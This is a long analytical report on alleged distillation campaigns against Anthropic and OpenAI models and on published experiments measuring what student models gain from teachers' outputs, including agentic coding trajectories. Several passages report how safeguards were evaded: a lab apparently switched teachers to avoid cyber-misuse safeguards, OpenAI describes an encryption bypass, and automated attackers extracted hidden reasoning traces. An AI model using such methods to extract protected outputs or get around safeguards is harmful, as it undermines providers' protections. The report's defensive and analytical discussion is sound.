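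Before releasing GLM 5.3, Zhipu's researchers used public collections of software vulnerabilities to write capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver proves it has broken into a system by finding hidden text. They first tried to collect cyber skills from Fable, Anthropic's strongest generally available model. According to Anthropic, Fable's safeguards against cyber misuse spoiled the results and Zhipu gave up. Zhipu then had another US developer's top model solve the challenges and used the older Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade the solutions.

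Anthropic says Zhipu's employees chose the replacement models because they thought those models had weaker safeguards. This account makes Anthropic's newest product look good, and the other developer has not given its own. If Anthropic's account is accurate, blocking one teacher model did not stop the campaign. Zhipu would have lost the difference between Fable and its next best choice, which is the counterfactual gain defined earlier. Nobody has published a measurement of that difference.

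### From exchanges to tokens

An exchange may contain a one-word grade or thousands of words of code, so the number of exchanges is a poor measure of how much text a campaign collected. In Interconnects, Lambert converted the February figures for Moonshot and MiniMax into tokens. The two companies made 16.4 million exchanges in total. He assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, which gives 164 to 410 billion, and rounded the result to 150 to 400 billion. Epoch AI estimated that MiniMax collected about 100 billion tokens, or about 7,700 per exchange, while Lambert's per-exchange range would give 130 to 325 billion.

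The NSA, CISA and FBI report only "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges" for six companies since late 2024, which is too vague to tell which of the other estimates is closer. A few billion tokens across a few million exchanges would average around a thousand tokens per exchange, but "billions" could equally mean hundreds of billions.

Much of the uncertainty is about what to count. In many agent systems, the program running the agent resends the whole session with every request, including the instructions, every earlier tool call and every result, because the model does not remember earlier requests. In a hypothetical session of 20 exchanges, the first request contains 5,000 tokens of instructions and code. In each exchange, the teacher writes 500 tokens and the tool returns 1,500 tokens of results, and all 2,000 are added to the next request. The second request is therefore 7,000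 tokens long, and the twentieth is 43,000.

Over the whole session, the teacher reads 480,000 tokens and writes 10,000, an average of 24,500 per exchange, which is near the top of Lambert's range. If each piece of text is counted only once, the session is 43,500 tokens long, or about 2,200 per exchange. Counting only the text the teacher writes gives 500 per exchange. All three averages are correct for the same session, but the largest is almost 50 times the smallest.

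The table applies these averages to three of Anthropic's counts. (Lambert and Epoch made their estimates for the February campaigns. The extension to Alibaba is only an illustration.)

| Tokens per exchange | DeepSeek, February (150,000 exchanges) | MiniMax, February (13 million) | Alibaba, May to July (151 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25,000 (Lambert, high) | 3.8 billion | 325 billion | 3.8 trillion |
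| 10,000 (Lambert, low) | 1.5 billion | 130 billion | 1.5 trillion |
| 7,700 (Epoch) | 1.2 billion | 100 billion | 1.2 trillion |
| 2,200 (invented session, repeats removed) | 0.3 billion | 29 billion | 330 billion |
| 500 (invented session, teacher's words only) | 0.08 billion | 6.5 billion | 76 billion |

A provider's bill and a student's use of someone else's chips both depend on everything the teacher reads and writes, though providers often charge less for text that a program sends repeatedly. The figure without repeats is more useful for estimating the size of a training set. The last row is closest to the amount of new material from the teacher, because developers usually train a student to reproduce only the teacher's words and treat the tool results as context. If a company also obtained reasoning traces, the teacher's share could be several times larger than 500 tokens.

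For comparison, DeepSeek made a set of small reasoning models by fine-tuning existing open models on about 800,000 examples generated with its R1 model. At roughly 5,000 tokens per example, that is about 4 billion tokens. Olmo 3's supervised fine-tuning set had 20 billion tokens, and Lambert, who worked on it, thought a set ten times that size would be very reasonable.

In every row of the table, MiniMax collected more than DeepSeek needed for its R1 experiment. MiniMax's collection ranges from a third of the size of Olmo 3's whole SFT set to 16 times its size, depending on the row. Alibaba's is larger than that set in every row. At Lambert's high figure, Alibaba's collection would be about two thirds the size of Olmo 3's pretraining data, which was 5.5 to 5.9 trillion tokens. It is hard to believe that Alibaba collected that much distinct teaching material, which suggests that much of the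 text was repeated or that the exchanges were shorter than that figure assumes. DeepSeek's February collection is smaller than the R1 set even at the highest estimate, and some of it was grading, which produces short answers.

Companies also discard much of what they collect. Lambert says the most common use of a teacher is to process existing data, which takes a great many tokens to produce a few good ones. If MiniMax kept one session in five after checking the results, its 29 billion tokens of distinct text would shrink to about 6 billion, still enough for a substantial round of SFT. Anthropic says its own distillation experiments produced significant gains from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. The volume collected therefore gives little reason to think the larger campaigns were ineffective, although a large collection of unsuitable text can make a student worse.

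### Gaps in the evidence

No outside body has audited any of these counts, but Anthropic described the kinds of evidence it used in February. It compared IP addresses and request metadata, and in some cases other companies had seen the same actors on their platforms. It also checked the timing of MiniMax's traffic against the company's public product plans. It says it traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers, and that details in Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of senior staff. If accurate, this is good evidence that those people used Claude, but weaker evidence about who was responsible for each of several million exchanges.

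OpenAI offered less support for its accusation. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, found no technical evidence or reasoning in OpenAI's post for attributing the attack to Moonshot. OpenAI told him that it was withholding further information "for security reasons". That may well be true, since publishing the signs it uses to recognise a campaign would help the next one avoid them. But outsiders then have to take OpenAI's word for an accusation against a competitor.

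Attribution is harder when several companies use the same intermediaries. Anthropic found that some accounts in Alibaba's traffic also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Anthropic expresses high confidence in its attributions overall but doesn't publish a margin of error or explain how it divided mixed traffic. An intermediary's ordinary customers may also have made some of the requests counted in a company's total.

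The accusers' accounts do not always match. The agencies say Moonshot extracted significant data from Fable 5 for Kimi K3, a claim Lambert disputes because of the models' release dates. Anthropic writes that only one of the distillation cases in its September report involved Fable, and it describes an attempt on Fable by Zhipu. Its published evidence on Moonshot mainly concerns Opus. However, Anthropic published only a selection of cases, so it may have left out something it told the government.

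These totals would miss a good deal of collection. A provider can count only what it detects on its own service, and Lambert noted that nobody knew how much the same companies were using other American models. SenseTime bought records of other people's exchanges with Claude from data vendors. To Anthropic, those exchanges would have looked like the original users' activity. Anthropic also says that MiniMax set up a company to resell access to Claude and OpenAI's models without disclosing its connection to the company, and infers that MiniMax did this to keep the customers' exchanges for training. The September report gives no exchange count for SenseTime or MiniMax.

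A fall in one provider's count does not mean that total collection has fallen. Anthropic said early evidence suggested its new safeguards had cut the data that distillers obtained by 90% to 99%, according to International Business Times UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*. The same article repeats claims from anonymous sources that DeepSeek and Moonshot responded by turning to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and relied heavily on it for their latest models. No published logs or training data confirm this. If the sources are right, some of the collection lost at Anthropic moved to OpenAI.

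The number of attempts can overstate how much a campaign collected. In OpenAI's internal tests, automated attackers trying to recover hidden reasoning succeeded 54.0% of the time on average against GPT-6 Astra, and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra with newer safeguards. At those rates, a thousand attempts would yield about 540 traces from GPT-6 Astra and 2 from GPT-6.2 Astra, though the provider would record the same number of requests.

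A developer may collect data and never use it, or try it and find that it doesn't help. Although providers can see what their own models output, they can't observe a rival's training runs. Anthropic makes its most definite claim of use about Alibaba, whose Qwen models it names. It says only that Zhipu "likely" used Claude's outputs throughout its training process, and for Xiaomi, it refers to data for future models.

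## How much a student gains in controlled experiments

Researchers have trained many students on outputs that anyone can collect from the teacher, so they know the teacher, the student and the data in each case. Most of this work concerns mathematics and similar reasoning problems, where a program can check the answer.

### DeepSeek's own students

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, used R1 to generate about 800,000 examples, then fine-tuned open models from Alibaba (Qwen) and Meta (Llama) on them. They left out reinforcement learning to isolate the effect of the examples. According to a survey, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), the roughly 800,000 samples in R1's own fine-tuning stage mixed reasoning with other material. If the students received the same mix, they saw fewer than 800,000 reasoning traces.

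The table shows the percentage of problems each model solved in a single attempt. AIME 2024 has 30 problems from a US high-school mathematics competition, GPQA Diamond has 198 doctoral-level science questions, and LiveCodeBench has programming problems.

| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 28.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| Qwen 7B | 55.5 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Qwen 14B | 69.7 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
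| Qwen 32B | 72.6 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Llama 8B | 50.4 | 49.0 | 39.6 |
| Llama 70B | 70.0 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
| R1 (the teacher) | 79.8 | 71.5 | 65.9 |

Larger Qwen students did better, though the improvement slowed after 14B. The 70B Llama student scored barely higher on AIME than the 14B Qwen student, probably because of what each family had learned in pretraining. AIME results alone also overstate the smallest student's ability. The 1.5B model beat OpenAI's GPT-4o on AIME by 28.9% to 9.3%, but scored well below it on the science and programming tests.

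These scores do not show how much the students gained, because the table has none from before the training. For the 32B student, the paper offers another baseline, a Qwen2.5 model of the same size that DeepSeek trained with more than 10,000 steps of RL on mathematics, code and science problems, without any examples from R1. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct can stand in for the untrained student, and *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) lists its scores on three tests. The last two columns give the gap recovered, R, from each starting point.

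| Test | Untrained | RL alone | Distilled | Teacher | R from untrained | R from RL alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 26.7 | 47.0 | 72.6 | 79.8 | 0.86 | 0.78 |
| MATH-500 | 84.0 | 91.6 | 94.3 | 97.3 | 0.77 | 0.47 |
| GPQA Diamond | 49.0 | 55.0 | 62.1 | 71.5 | 0.58 | 0.43 |
| LiveCodeBench | – | 40.2 | 57.2 | 65.9 | – | 0.66 |

On AIME, the distilled model scored 45.9 points higher than the untrained model and 25.6 points higher than the model trained with RL. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, its lead over the RL model was only 2.7 points. If RL was the developer's next best option, the gain over RL is the counterfactual gain. The gain over RL is less stable than the gain over the untrained model, because it depends on how well developers could do RL on a 32B model in January 2025.

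A developer can also distill a model first and then apply RL. *OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten et al., 2025) compared several 7B and 8B models, including two that other teams had made by applying RL to DeepSeek's distilled 7B student. The distilled student scored 51.3% on AIME, and the RL versions scored 68.3% and 71.0%. That fits Lambert's and Beren's view that the teacher gets the student started and RL produces much of the remaining improvement. But the paper's own 7B model scored 69.0% purely by imitating a teacher, using a better set of examples. At this size, improving the examples helped about as much as adding an RL stage.

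### How much data a student needs

The largest campaigns matter most if a student keeps improving with every additional example. If a few thousand examples are enough, even a small campaign could be valuable, and a provider that blocks 90% of the traffic may not achieve much.

Muennighoff and colleagues tested how few examples would be enough. They collected 59,029 questions and obtained a reasoning trace and answer to each from Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. To narrow the set to 1,000, they discarded questions that either of two Qwen models could solve, spread the selection over 50 subjects, and favoured longer traces. Fine-tuning the 32B Qwen model on these 1,000 examples took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips. The student solved 8 of the 30 AIME problems before fine-tuning and 15 after. The teacher solved 18, so R is 7/10, or 0.7. With so few problems, solving one more would have raised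 R by 0.1.

(The paper's headline figure is higher, at 17 problems. The researchers got there by adding the word "Wait" whenever the model tried to stop thinking, which made it continue. That improvement came from extra computing at the time of answering.)

Other groups have distilled into 32B Qwen models with larger datasets. The table uses 26.7% as the starting score for all of them, though this is only approximate for DeepSeek's student.

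| Training set | Examples | Teacher and its AIME score | Student's AIME score | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | 1,000 | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, 60.0 | 50.0 | 0.70 |
| Sky-T1 | 17,000 | QwQ-32B-Preview, 50.0 | 43.3 | 0.71 |
| Bespoke-Stratos | 17,000 | R1, 79.8 | 63.3 | 0.69 |
| DeepSeek | 800,000 | R1, 79.8 | 72.6 | 0.86 |

The two sets from R1 suggest steeply diminishing returns. The smaller set, with 17,000 examples, added about 37 points, and a set 47 times as large added 9 more. This comparison is rough because the sets differ in their questions as well as their size. Muennighoff and colleagues made a cleaner comparison within their own data and found that training on all 59,000 examples was not substantially better than training on the selected 1,000.

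A campaign using this method would still need all 59,000 exchanges to get its 1,000 training examples, because the researchers chose the examples partly by the length of the teacher's traces, which they had to collect first. When they selected 1,000 at random, or by length or variety alone, the student did around 30% worse on AIME on average.

An even smaller set produced a similar result. From tens of millions of problems, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) selected 817 that strong reasoning models often failed to solve. In *LIMO*, they report that a model trained on solutions to these problems scored 57.1% on AIME, while earlier models trained on about 100 times as many conventional solutions had scored 6.5%. LIMO's solutions come from several sources, including official ones, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of a single teacher. Ye and colleagues argue that the student already learned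 the mathematics in pretraining, and that a few hundred examples of working through a problem at length are enough to teach it to use that knowledge.

If they are right, a student needs little data to make this kind of gain, but it can make most of it only once. A model that has never produced long reasoning can gain a lot from its first thousand traces. A 2026 model that already reasons at length has had that benefit, so its developer would need something else from Claude or GPT, such as solutions to problems the model still gets wrong.

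Smaller students fit this account less well. Guha and colleagues report that a 7B student scored 14.3% on AIME after training on the same 17,000 Bespoke-Stratos examples that lifted a 32B student to 63.3%. The 7B model had scored 15.0% before that training. Students trained on later versions, with 114,000, 1 million and 1.2 million examples, scored 29.3%, 60.7% and 69.0%. Some of that rise came from better questions and, in the last version, a change of teacher. Even so, the 7B student evidently needed far more data than the 32B student to learn the same skill, probably because it had less mathematical ability for the training to bring out.

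The choice of questions also strongly affects how much a student gains. Guha and colleagues ran more than 1,000 controlled experiments, training the same 7B model on 31,600 examples each time. The student averaged 27.5% on the coding tests with one source of programming questions and 7.0% with another, although R1 had written all the answers. Drawing the questions from the best one or two sources worked better than mixing 8 or 16. Asking the teacher the same question up to 16 times also helped, which suggests that repeated prompts in a provider's logs may still improve the student.

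These results weaken any argument that relies only on the number of exchanges. Judging by the 32B experiments, the 150,000 exchanges with Claude that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek in February 2026 would have been enough for an effective reasoning training set. But some of that traffic was for other purposes, and DeepSeek's models could already reason. A hundred million exchanges on poorly chosen questions could barely improve a student.

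The test scores are also uncertain. Guha and colleagues report that their 7B model beat DeepSeek's distilled 7B model by 20.5 points on GPQA Diamond. They give DeepSeek's model 33.2%, but DeepSeek had reported 49.1%, which would reduce the lead to 4.6 points. Differences in how two groups run the same test can evidently be as large as the effects they are trying to measure.

### When a better model is a worse teacher

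Guha and colleagues used R1 as their standard teacher until they compared it with others. QwQ-32B, a much smaller model from Alibaba, scored lower than R1 on the target tests but produced better students. Lambert described the same pattern from his own work. This may be because QwQ's way of writing was easier for the Qwen2.5 student to imitate, since Alibaba made both models.

The stronger teacher does sometimes produce the better student. Muennighoff and colleagues later released s1.1, a better version of their model. According to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), they replaced Gemini's traces with R1's for this version. Their student had 32 billion parameters, while the one that learned more from QwQ had 7 billion.

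Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, studied the relation between teacher and student systematically. Working mainly at Apple, they trained students and teachers of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters. They judged each model by its cross-entropy loss, the average of −log p over the words that actually come next in a body of web text. A lower loss is better. They found that this formula predicts the student's loss, L_S, to within about 1%:

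L_S = L_T + L_T^(−c₀) · [1 + (L_T / (d₁ · L̃_S))^(1/f₁)]^(−c₁f₁) · (A/N^α + B/D^β)^γ

Here L_T is the teacher's loss, N is the number of parameters in the student, and D is the number of tokens it trains on. L̃_S is the loss the same student would have reached by ordinary training on D tokens. The other letters are positive constants the researchers estimated from their experiments.

Everything after the first L_T is a penalty for imperfect imitation. The last bracket shrinks as the student grows or sees more data, so a student with unlimited size and data would exactly match its teacher. The two factors before it grow as the teacher improves, because a better teacher is harder to copy. The constant d₁ sets the level of teacher performance, relative to what the student could achieve alone, at which the rate of this growth changes.

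Suppose, using invented numbers, that a teacher has a loss of 2.6 and the penalty is 0.2, so the student ends at 2.8. With a better teacher, at 2.4, the penalty rises to 0.3 and the student improves to 2.7. With an even better teacher, at 2.2, the penalty rises to 0.6 and the student is back at 2.8. Researchers call this decline under a stronger teacher the capacity gap. Busbridge and colleagues found that the teacher's size and training data affected the student only through the teacher's loss, so a teacher isn't unsuitable simply because it is large.

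An earlier paper, *Towards the Law of Capacity Gap in Distilling Language Models* (2023), proposed that developers could calculate the best teacher size from the student's size. The Apple results also link the two, and they imply that the best teacher gets stronger as the student grows. A laboratory with a 7B student may do well to avoid the leading model as a teacher, but that advice should apply less to a company whose student has hundreds of billions of parameters.

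*Beyond Imitation* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) looked at the same difficulty in individual solutions by showing a student the first 25%, 50% or 75% of a correct solution and letting it finish. Qwen3's 0.6B model finished correctly 71.0% of the time, and the 4B model 91.9%. The difference came mostly from 500 solutions classed in advance as fragile for the smallest model. The 0.6B model completed 48.0% of those correctly, and the 4B model 84.8%. A correct solution is of limited use to a student that cannot take the next step after seeing the previous ones.

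The Apple study also compared distillation with ordinary training on the same amount of text. Distillation worked better when the teacher already existed and the student had limited data or computing power. With enough of either, ordinary training always caught up, though this took longer for larger students. Distillation was never better when the developer also had to train the teacher and used it for only one student. A company that queries a rival's model is close to the favourable case, because somebody else has paid to train the teacher.

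The formula does not apply directly to a campaign, for two reasons. Busbridge and colleagues gave their students the teacher's full probabilities, which a commercial interface usually does not supply. They also measured how well the students predicted web text, and a model's loss on web text is a poor guide to whether it can finish a hard proof. The idea of a capacity gap applies to campaigns better than the formula's numbers do.

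### What the reasoning traces contribute

The developers of s1, OpenThoughts and DeepSeek's students could read their teachers' reasoning traces in full. A campaign against a model that hides or summarises its reasoning may obtain much less of it, and if most of the benefit comes from the traces, the campaign's results would be correspondingly worse.

Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, tested a defence in which a second model rewrites the teacher's reasoning so that students learn less from it, while keeping the final answers correct and the text coherent. They trained students on the original and the rewritten versions. The most effective rewriting cut student accuracy by up to 61.3%, and stronger students lost more than weaker ones. The researchers suggest that capable students learn the corrupted reasoning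 more thoroughly.

In the s1 experiment, by contrast, the student learned well from genuine reasoning that often ended in a wrong answer. Muennighoff and colleagues used a model as a grader, and it marked only 53.6% of the 1,000 training examples correct, yet training on them nearly doubled the student's AIME score. Guha and colleagues tried numerous ways of filtering out bad answers, and none improved their students significantly. Since students trained on correct answers with spoiled reasoning did poorly, the working seems to teach much more than the result for this kind of problem.

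How much more a student gains from reasoning traces is harder to establish. The 61.3% doesn't measure the traces' share of the gain, because spoiled traces can teach a student bad habits that it wouldn't learn from having no traces at all. To measure that share, one would train the same student on the same teacher's answers with and without the reasoning. LIMO's comparison with models trained on conventional solutions also suggests that traces help, but those models were trained on different problems as well.

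How much a provider must remove is also unclear. Ma and colleagues note that an earlier method, which deleted the model's remarks to itself and put each conclusion before the steps leading to it, had only a limited effect on students. Such edits may therefore leave most of the text's teaching value intact. A short summary that omits the steps would presumably keep some of that value, but less.

### From small students to near-frontier ones

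The largest student in the experiments above has 70 billion parameters, and most have 32 billion or fewer. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion. Unlike the students in these experiments, a near-frontier student may also already be almost as good as its teacher.

Li and colleagues argue that gains diminish as the student improves. They trained four sizes of Qwen3 to match the full probabilities of a teacher one size larger. For the mathematics test, they trained the students on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and tested them on harder olympiad problems. The 0.6B student gained 4.30 points, the 1.7B student gained 2.58, the 4B student gained nothing, and the 8B student lost 1.03.

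However, the teachers' leads shrank too. The paper gives each model's score before distillation, so readers can calculate R for every student except the largest, because the comparison includes no score for its 14B teacher.

| Student and teacher | Maths: teacher's lead | Maths: gain | Maths: R | Code: teacher's lead | Code: gain | Code: R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B from 1.7B | 15.66 | 4.30 | 0.27 | 24.39 | 3.66 | 0.15 |
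| 1.7B from 4B | 11.19 | 2.58 | 0.23 | 15.85 | 2.44 | 0.15 |
| 4B from 8B | 1.89 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 9.15 | 1.83 | 0.20 |

The 4B student had less than two points to learn in mathematics, so its failure to improve is hardly surprising. In code, where the teachers kept a clear lead, the share recovered did not fall. The design also makes it harder to compare students of different sizes, because the researchers updated all the weights of the two smaller students but used a partial method that takes less compute for the larger ones, and they ran each experiment with a single random seed. The 4B student's gain in code amounts to only three of the test's 164 problems. The results are good evidence that a student gains little from a teacher that is scarcely better, but weak evidence that strong students in general learn less.

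In another of their experiments, students that matched the teacher's full probabilities did better than students that imitated its recorded words, by 15.8 points when the training solutions were fragile and 8.8 points when they were not. A company that can collect only text misses that advantage, but a large student probably loses less, because fewer solutions are fragile for it.

DeepSeek's account of how it made R1 is the nearest thing to an experiment on a large student. The starting model, V3-Base, has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for each token. It solved 15.6% of AIME problems before SFT or RL. After SFT on a few thousand reasoning examples, it solved 59.0%, and a round of RL raised that to 74.0%. R1-Zero, which DeepSeek made by training V3-Base with RL alone, solved 77.9%.

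A few thousand examples greatly improved the large model at first, as the work on 32B students would predict, but after RL the advantage was gone, at least on this test. The 32B student, by contrast, reached 72.6% with R1's examples and 47.0% with RL alone. Guo and colleagues also report that RL brought no meaningful AIME gains in early trials with a 7B and a 16B model. A large model can learn through RL much of what a small one needs a teacher for, so its counterfactual gain from the teacher's examples is smaller.

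The benefit also appeared on LiveCodeBench, where R1-Zero scored 50.0% and the model that had both the examples and the RL scored 63.5%. The latter model also followed instructions much better, but it scored five points lower on GPQA. These results are uneven, as Lambert said of distillation generally. The comparison is also a by-product of DeepSeek's development work, so the two versions may have differed in more than the examples.

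DeepSeek has an interest in showing that its models can learn to reason without help, and R1-Zero was not entirely free of other models' influence. The company says it did not deliberately add synthetic data to V3-Base, R1-Zero's base model, but some of the web pages it collected contained many answers written by OpenAI models. As a check, it applied RL to an older 7B mathematics model, which Alibaba had released before OpenAI's first reasoning model. That model reached 22.3% on AIME, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's own instruction-tuned version. RL can therefore produce some reasoning without traces from OpenAI's reasoning models in the pretraining data, though this model scored far below R1-Zero's 77.9%.

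The result for DeepSeek-V3, another large student, is harder to interpret. *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025) lists V3, a general assistant built on the same base model as R1, among the models that their developers fine-tuned on long reasoning from another model. On AIME 2025, V3 solved an average of 3.3 problems out of 15, while R1 averaged 11.3. Training partly on a reasoning model's output evidently didn't bring V3 close to R1, but without V3's score before that training, we can't tell how much the data helped.

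A near-frontier student should be able to learn from stronger teachers than a small student can, and from fewer examples. But it also has less to learn, and RL is a better alternative for it. In mathematics, it might therefore close much of the remaining gap with its teacher yet gain only a few points, and distillation might improve on RL by less than it did for DeepSeek's 32B student. This estimate assumes that RL is practical, as it is when a program can check answers quickly. When DeepSeek released R1, it had made little use of RL for software engineering because evaluating each attempt took too long, and R1 was not much better than V3 at that work. Developers have fewer good substitutes for a teacher's examples when attempts are slow or hard to check.

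## Whether agentic and coding skills can be learned from a teacher's transcripts

The largest distillation campaigns against Claude targeted agentic coding, a skill in which attempts are slow and often hard to check. To fix a bug, an agent searches the code, runs programs, edits files and reads the results, often over dozens of steps. Open experiments show that a student model can learn much of this from a teacher's trajectories, but that it usually learns more if it also makes its own attempts. The best-tested way of combining the two requires information that commercial interfaces usually don't provide.

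### Why an agent is harder to copy than an answer

*From Patches to Trajectories* (2026) writes out the training objective for software agents. At step t the agent sees a history hₜ, which holds the task description, its own earlier responses and the results they produced. It then writes a response yₜ, made up of some reasoning and an action such as a command or an edit. As with single answers, SFT minimises the average of

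−log p(yₜ | hₜ)

over every step of every trajectory in the training set, where p is the student's probability for the teacher's response.

All these histories come from the teacher's work, but once the student works alone, its histories contain its own mistakes. If it breaks a file's indentation and the teacher never did, no training example shows how to fix it. *Beyond Domain-Routed Supervision* (2026) describes the general problem as a mismatch between the text that precedes each word in training and the text that precedes it in use.

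Long tasks make this worse. Suppose a student has a 1% chance at each step of making a mistake it cannot recover from. It gets through one step 99% of the time, but through 50 steps only 0.99⁵⁰, or 61%, of the time. If the chance is 2%, the figures are 98% and 36%. A difference that would hardly register on single answers costs the agent 25 points. (Real agents recover from some mistakes, for instance when a failing test alerts them, so the actual loss is smaller.)

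An agent also needs an environment to work in. A developer can collect mathematics data just by sending the teacher questions. Collecting data on a bug fix requires the code from before the repair, a container with the right version of every library, and tests that check whether the repair worked. The teacher sends back text, and the developer's own machines run the commands. A company that buys records of other people's sessions, as SenseTime did, can use the text for SFT, but its student cannot practise on those tasks until somebody rebuilds the environments.

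Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) automated this preparation in *Immersion in the GitHub Universe*. One agent installed each project in a container and a second wrote tests, both using DeepSeek models. A third wrote the problem description using Gemini 3 Pro, chosen because it revealed the solution less often. From 6 million pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code, the system produced 100,000 tasks with working tests. Four senior doctoral students checked 100 of them and found 94 valid. Existing models therefore did a great deal of work before any teacher attempted a task.

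### One bug, from the teacher's attempt to the student's

In a hypothetical example, a library crashes when it reads an empty configuration file. The repair must make two failing tests pass without breaking 68 others that already pass (both counts are the medians in Zhao and colleagues' dataset). The developer lets the teacher try five times, as Zhao and colleagues did, with up to 100 turns per attempt.

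In one attempt, the teacher reproduces the crash, opens the parser, adds a check, reruns the tests and submits its change in 12 responses. In another, it fixes the crash but breaks comment handling, so one of the 68 tests fails and the developer discards the attempt. If three of the five attempts pass every test, and each has 12 responses, they provide 36 history-response pairs for SFT.

The tests check only the final state of the code, but *From Patches to Trajectories* points out that the student is trained to imitate every response in a trajectory that passes. A trajectory that ends in a correct repair can therefore still be a bad example. If the teacher first spent four turns editing the wrong file, the student learns to do that too.

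After SFT, the student attempts the same bug eight times. Two attempts pass all the tests and score 1, and the other six score 0. A common form of RL subtracts the average score of the other seven attempts from each attempt's score. A successful attempt gets 1 − 1/7, or 0.86, and a failed one gets 0 − 2/7, or −0.29. Training then makes the words of successful attempts more likely and those of failed ones less likely.

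If all eight attempts at a task fail, there is no difference between their scores and the student learns nothing. A student that solves a task 1% of the time has only an 8% chance of succeeding at least once in eight attempts. At a success rate of 24%, that chance rises to 89%. The teacher's trajectories can therefore help the student beyond the points they add directly, because they may raise its success rate enough for RL to start working.

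### What training on trajectories adds

The usual test of these skills is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues from Python projects, scored by the percentage the model resolves. Zhao and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3.2 make five attempts at each of 25,000 tasks. Of the 125,000 attempts, 71,498 passed, totaling about 3.5 billion tokens. If attempts averaged 50 turns, all 125,000 would have needed 6.25 million exchanges, about half the number Anthropic attributed to MiniMax in February.

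SFT on these trajectories raised a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model from 22.0% to 64.0%. The teacher scored 73.1%, so the fraction of the gap recovered, R, is 42.0/51.1, or 0.82. R is approximate because the teacher's score seems to be DeepSeek's own figure, perhaps from a different agent program. Alibaba's coding version of the same model scored 51.6%.

Two older collections show how much the results have improved. SWE-Gym has 2,400 tasks from 11 projects. *SWE-smith* (2025) describes 50,000 tasks, most with artificial bugs, from 128 projects. Zhao and colleagues reran both with their own teacher and student models.

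| Tasks | Original student | Zhao and colleagues' student |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Gym | 20.6 | 54.8 |
| SWE-smith | 40.2 | 54.6 |
| Zhao and colleagues' own | – | 64.0 |

The tasks in the first two rows did not change, so the improvement came from a stronger teacher, a newer student, and probably more trajectories. The experiment doesn't separate their effects. In the last column, the teacher and student stay the same, and a larger and more varied set of tasks adds about 9 points.

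In *OpenThoughts-Agent*, Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) used supervised fine-tuning to train Qwen3-32B for several kinds of agentic work at once, on 100,000 trajectories from a compressed version of GLM-4.7, an open model from Zhipu. Qwen3-32B's score rose from 29.1% to 54.0% on SWE-bench Verified, and from 7.5% to 26.2% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which has 89 command-line tasks in fields from security to biology.

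The design of this dataset came from more than 100 smaller experiments, each of which trained an 8B student on about 10,000 trajectories. The choice of tasks mattered most. Across 95 task sources, the student's score on a 100-task sample of SWE-bench Verified ranged from 0% to 32%. More teacher attempts at the same tasks stopped helping somewhere between 31,600 and 100,000 trajectories, but rewriting the tasks into new variants kept raising scores. This fits Lambert's remark in his August article that finding the prompts is often the hardest part of SFT today, especially prompts with environments that RL can use later.

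Raoof and colleagues also changed the teacher while keeping the tasks the same.

| Teacher | SWE-bench Verified (100 tasks) | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 33.3 | 8.2 |
| GLM-5 | 33.0 | 7.5 |
| GLM-4.7 | 28.0 | 8.6 |
| GLM-4.6 | 26.0 | 6.4 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 21.7 | 3.8 |
| Student before training | 5.3 | 1.5 |

GPT-5.3-Codex was the best of the five teachers at these tasks but produced the worst student, possibly because OpenAI hides its models' reasoning. The other four teachers are open models, so anyone can run them and read their reasoning in full. Lambert thinks an agent's outputs would be very hard to train on without the reasoning. If the missing reasoning explains the result, a campaign that extracted GPT's reasoning traces would do better than this experiment suggests. The result may instead reflect a capacity gap, as in the mathematics experiments, in which case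 the traces would help less.

Trajectories from another model don't make a complete training set. *ZGCM-1* (2026), which describes an open model for mathematics and web research, reports that supervised fine-tuning on agent data alone made the model worse at interacting with its tools and users. Mixing in general examples of reasoning and instruction-following produced a better agent. A developer without good general data would get less from a rival's trajectories.

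It is uncertain how this carries over to much larger students. *SWE-Dev* (2025) reports that extra trajectories helped larger models more than smaller ones, but its models were far smaller than Kimi K3. Open teachers are also common now. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) describes an SFT set of about 430,000 agentic trajectories, most of them from Zhipu's GLM-5.2. A university group would therefore lose little without access to Claude, but GLM-5.2 can't replace a stronger teacher for Zhipu, which built it.

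### What reinforcement learning adds

Raoof and colleagues trained the 8B student with SFT, with RL, and with both, so their results allow a rough division of the credit.

| Training | SWE-bench Verified (100 tasks) | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.3 | 1.5 |
| RL alone | 1.0 | 1.9 |
| SFT alone | 23.7 | 6.7 |
| SFT, then RL | 35.7 | 13.5 |

On the SWE-bench sample, SFT added 18.4 points and RL then added another 12.0. But RL without SFT lowered the score by 4.3 points, so for this model the effect of each stage depends on the other, and the 12-point gain can't be credited to RL alone.

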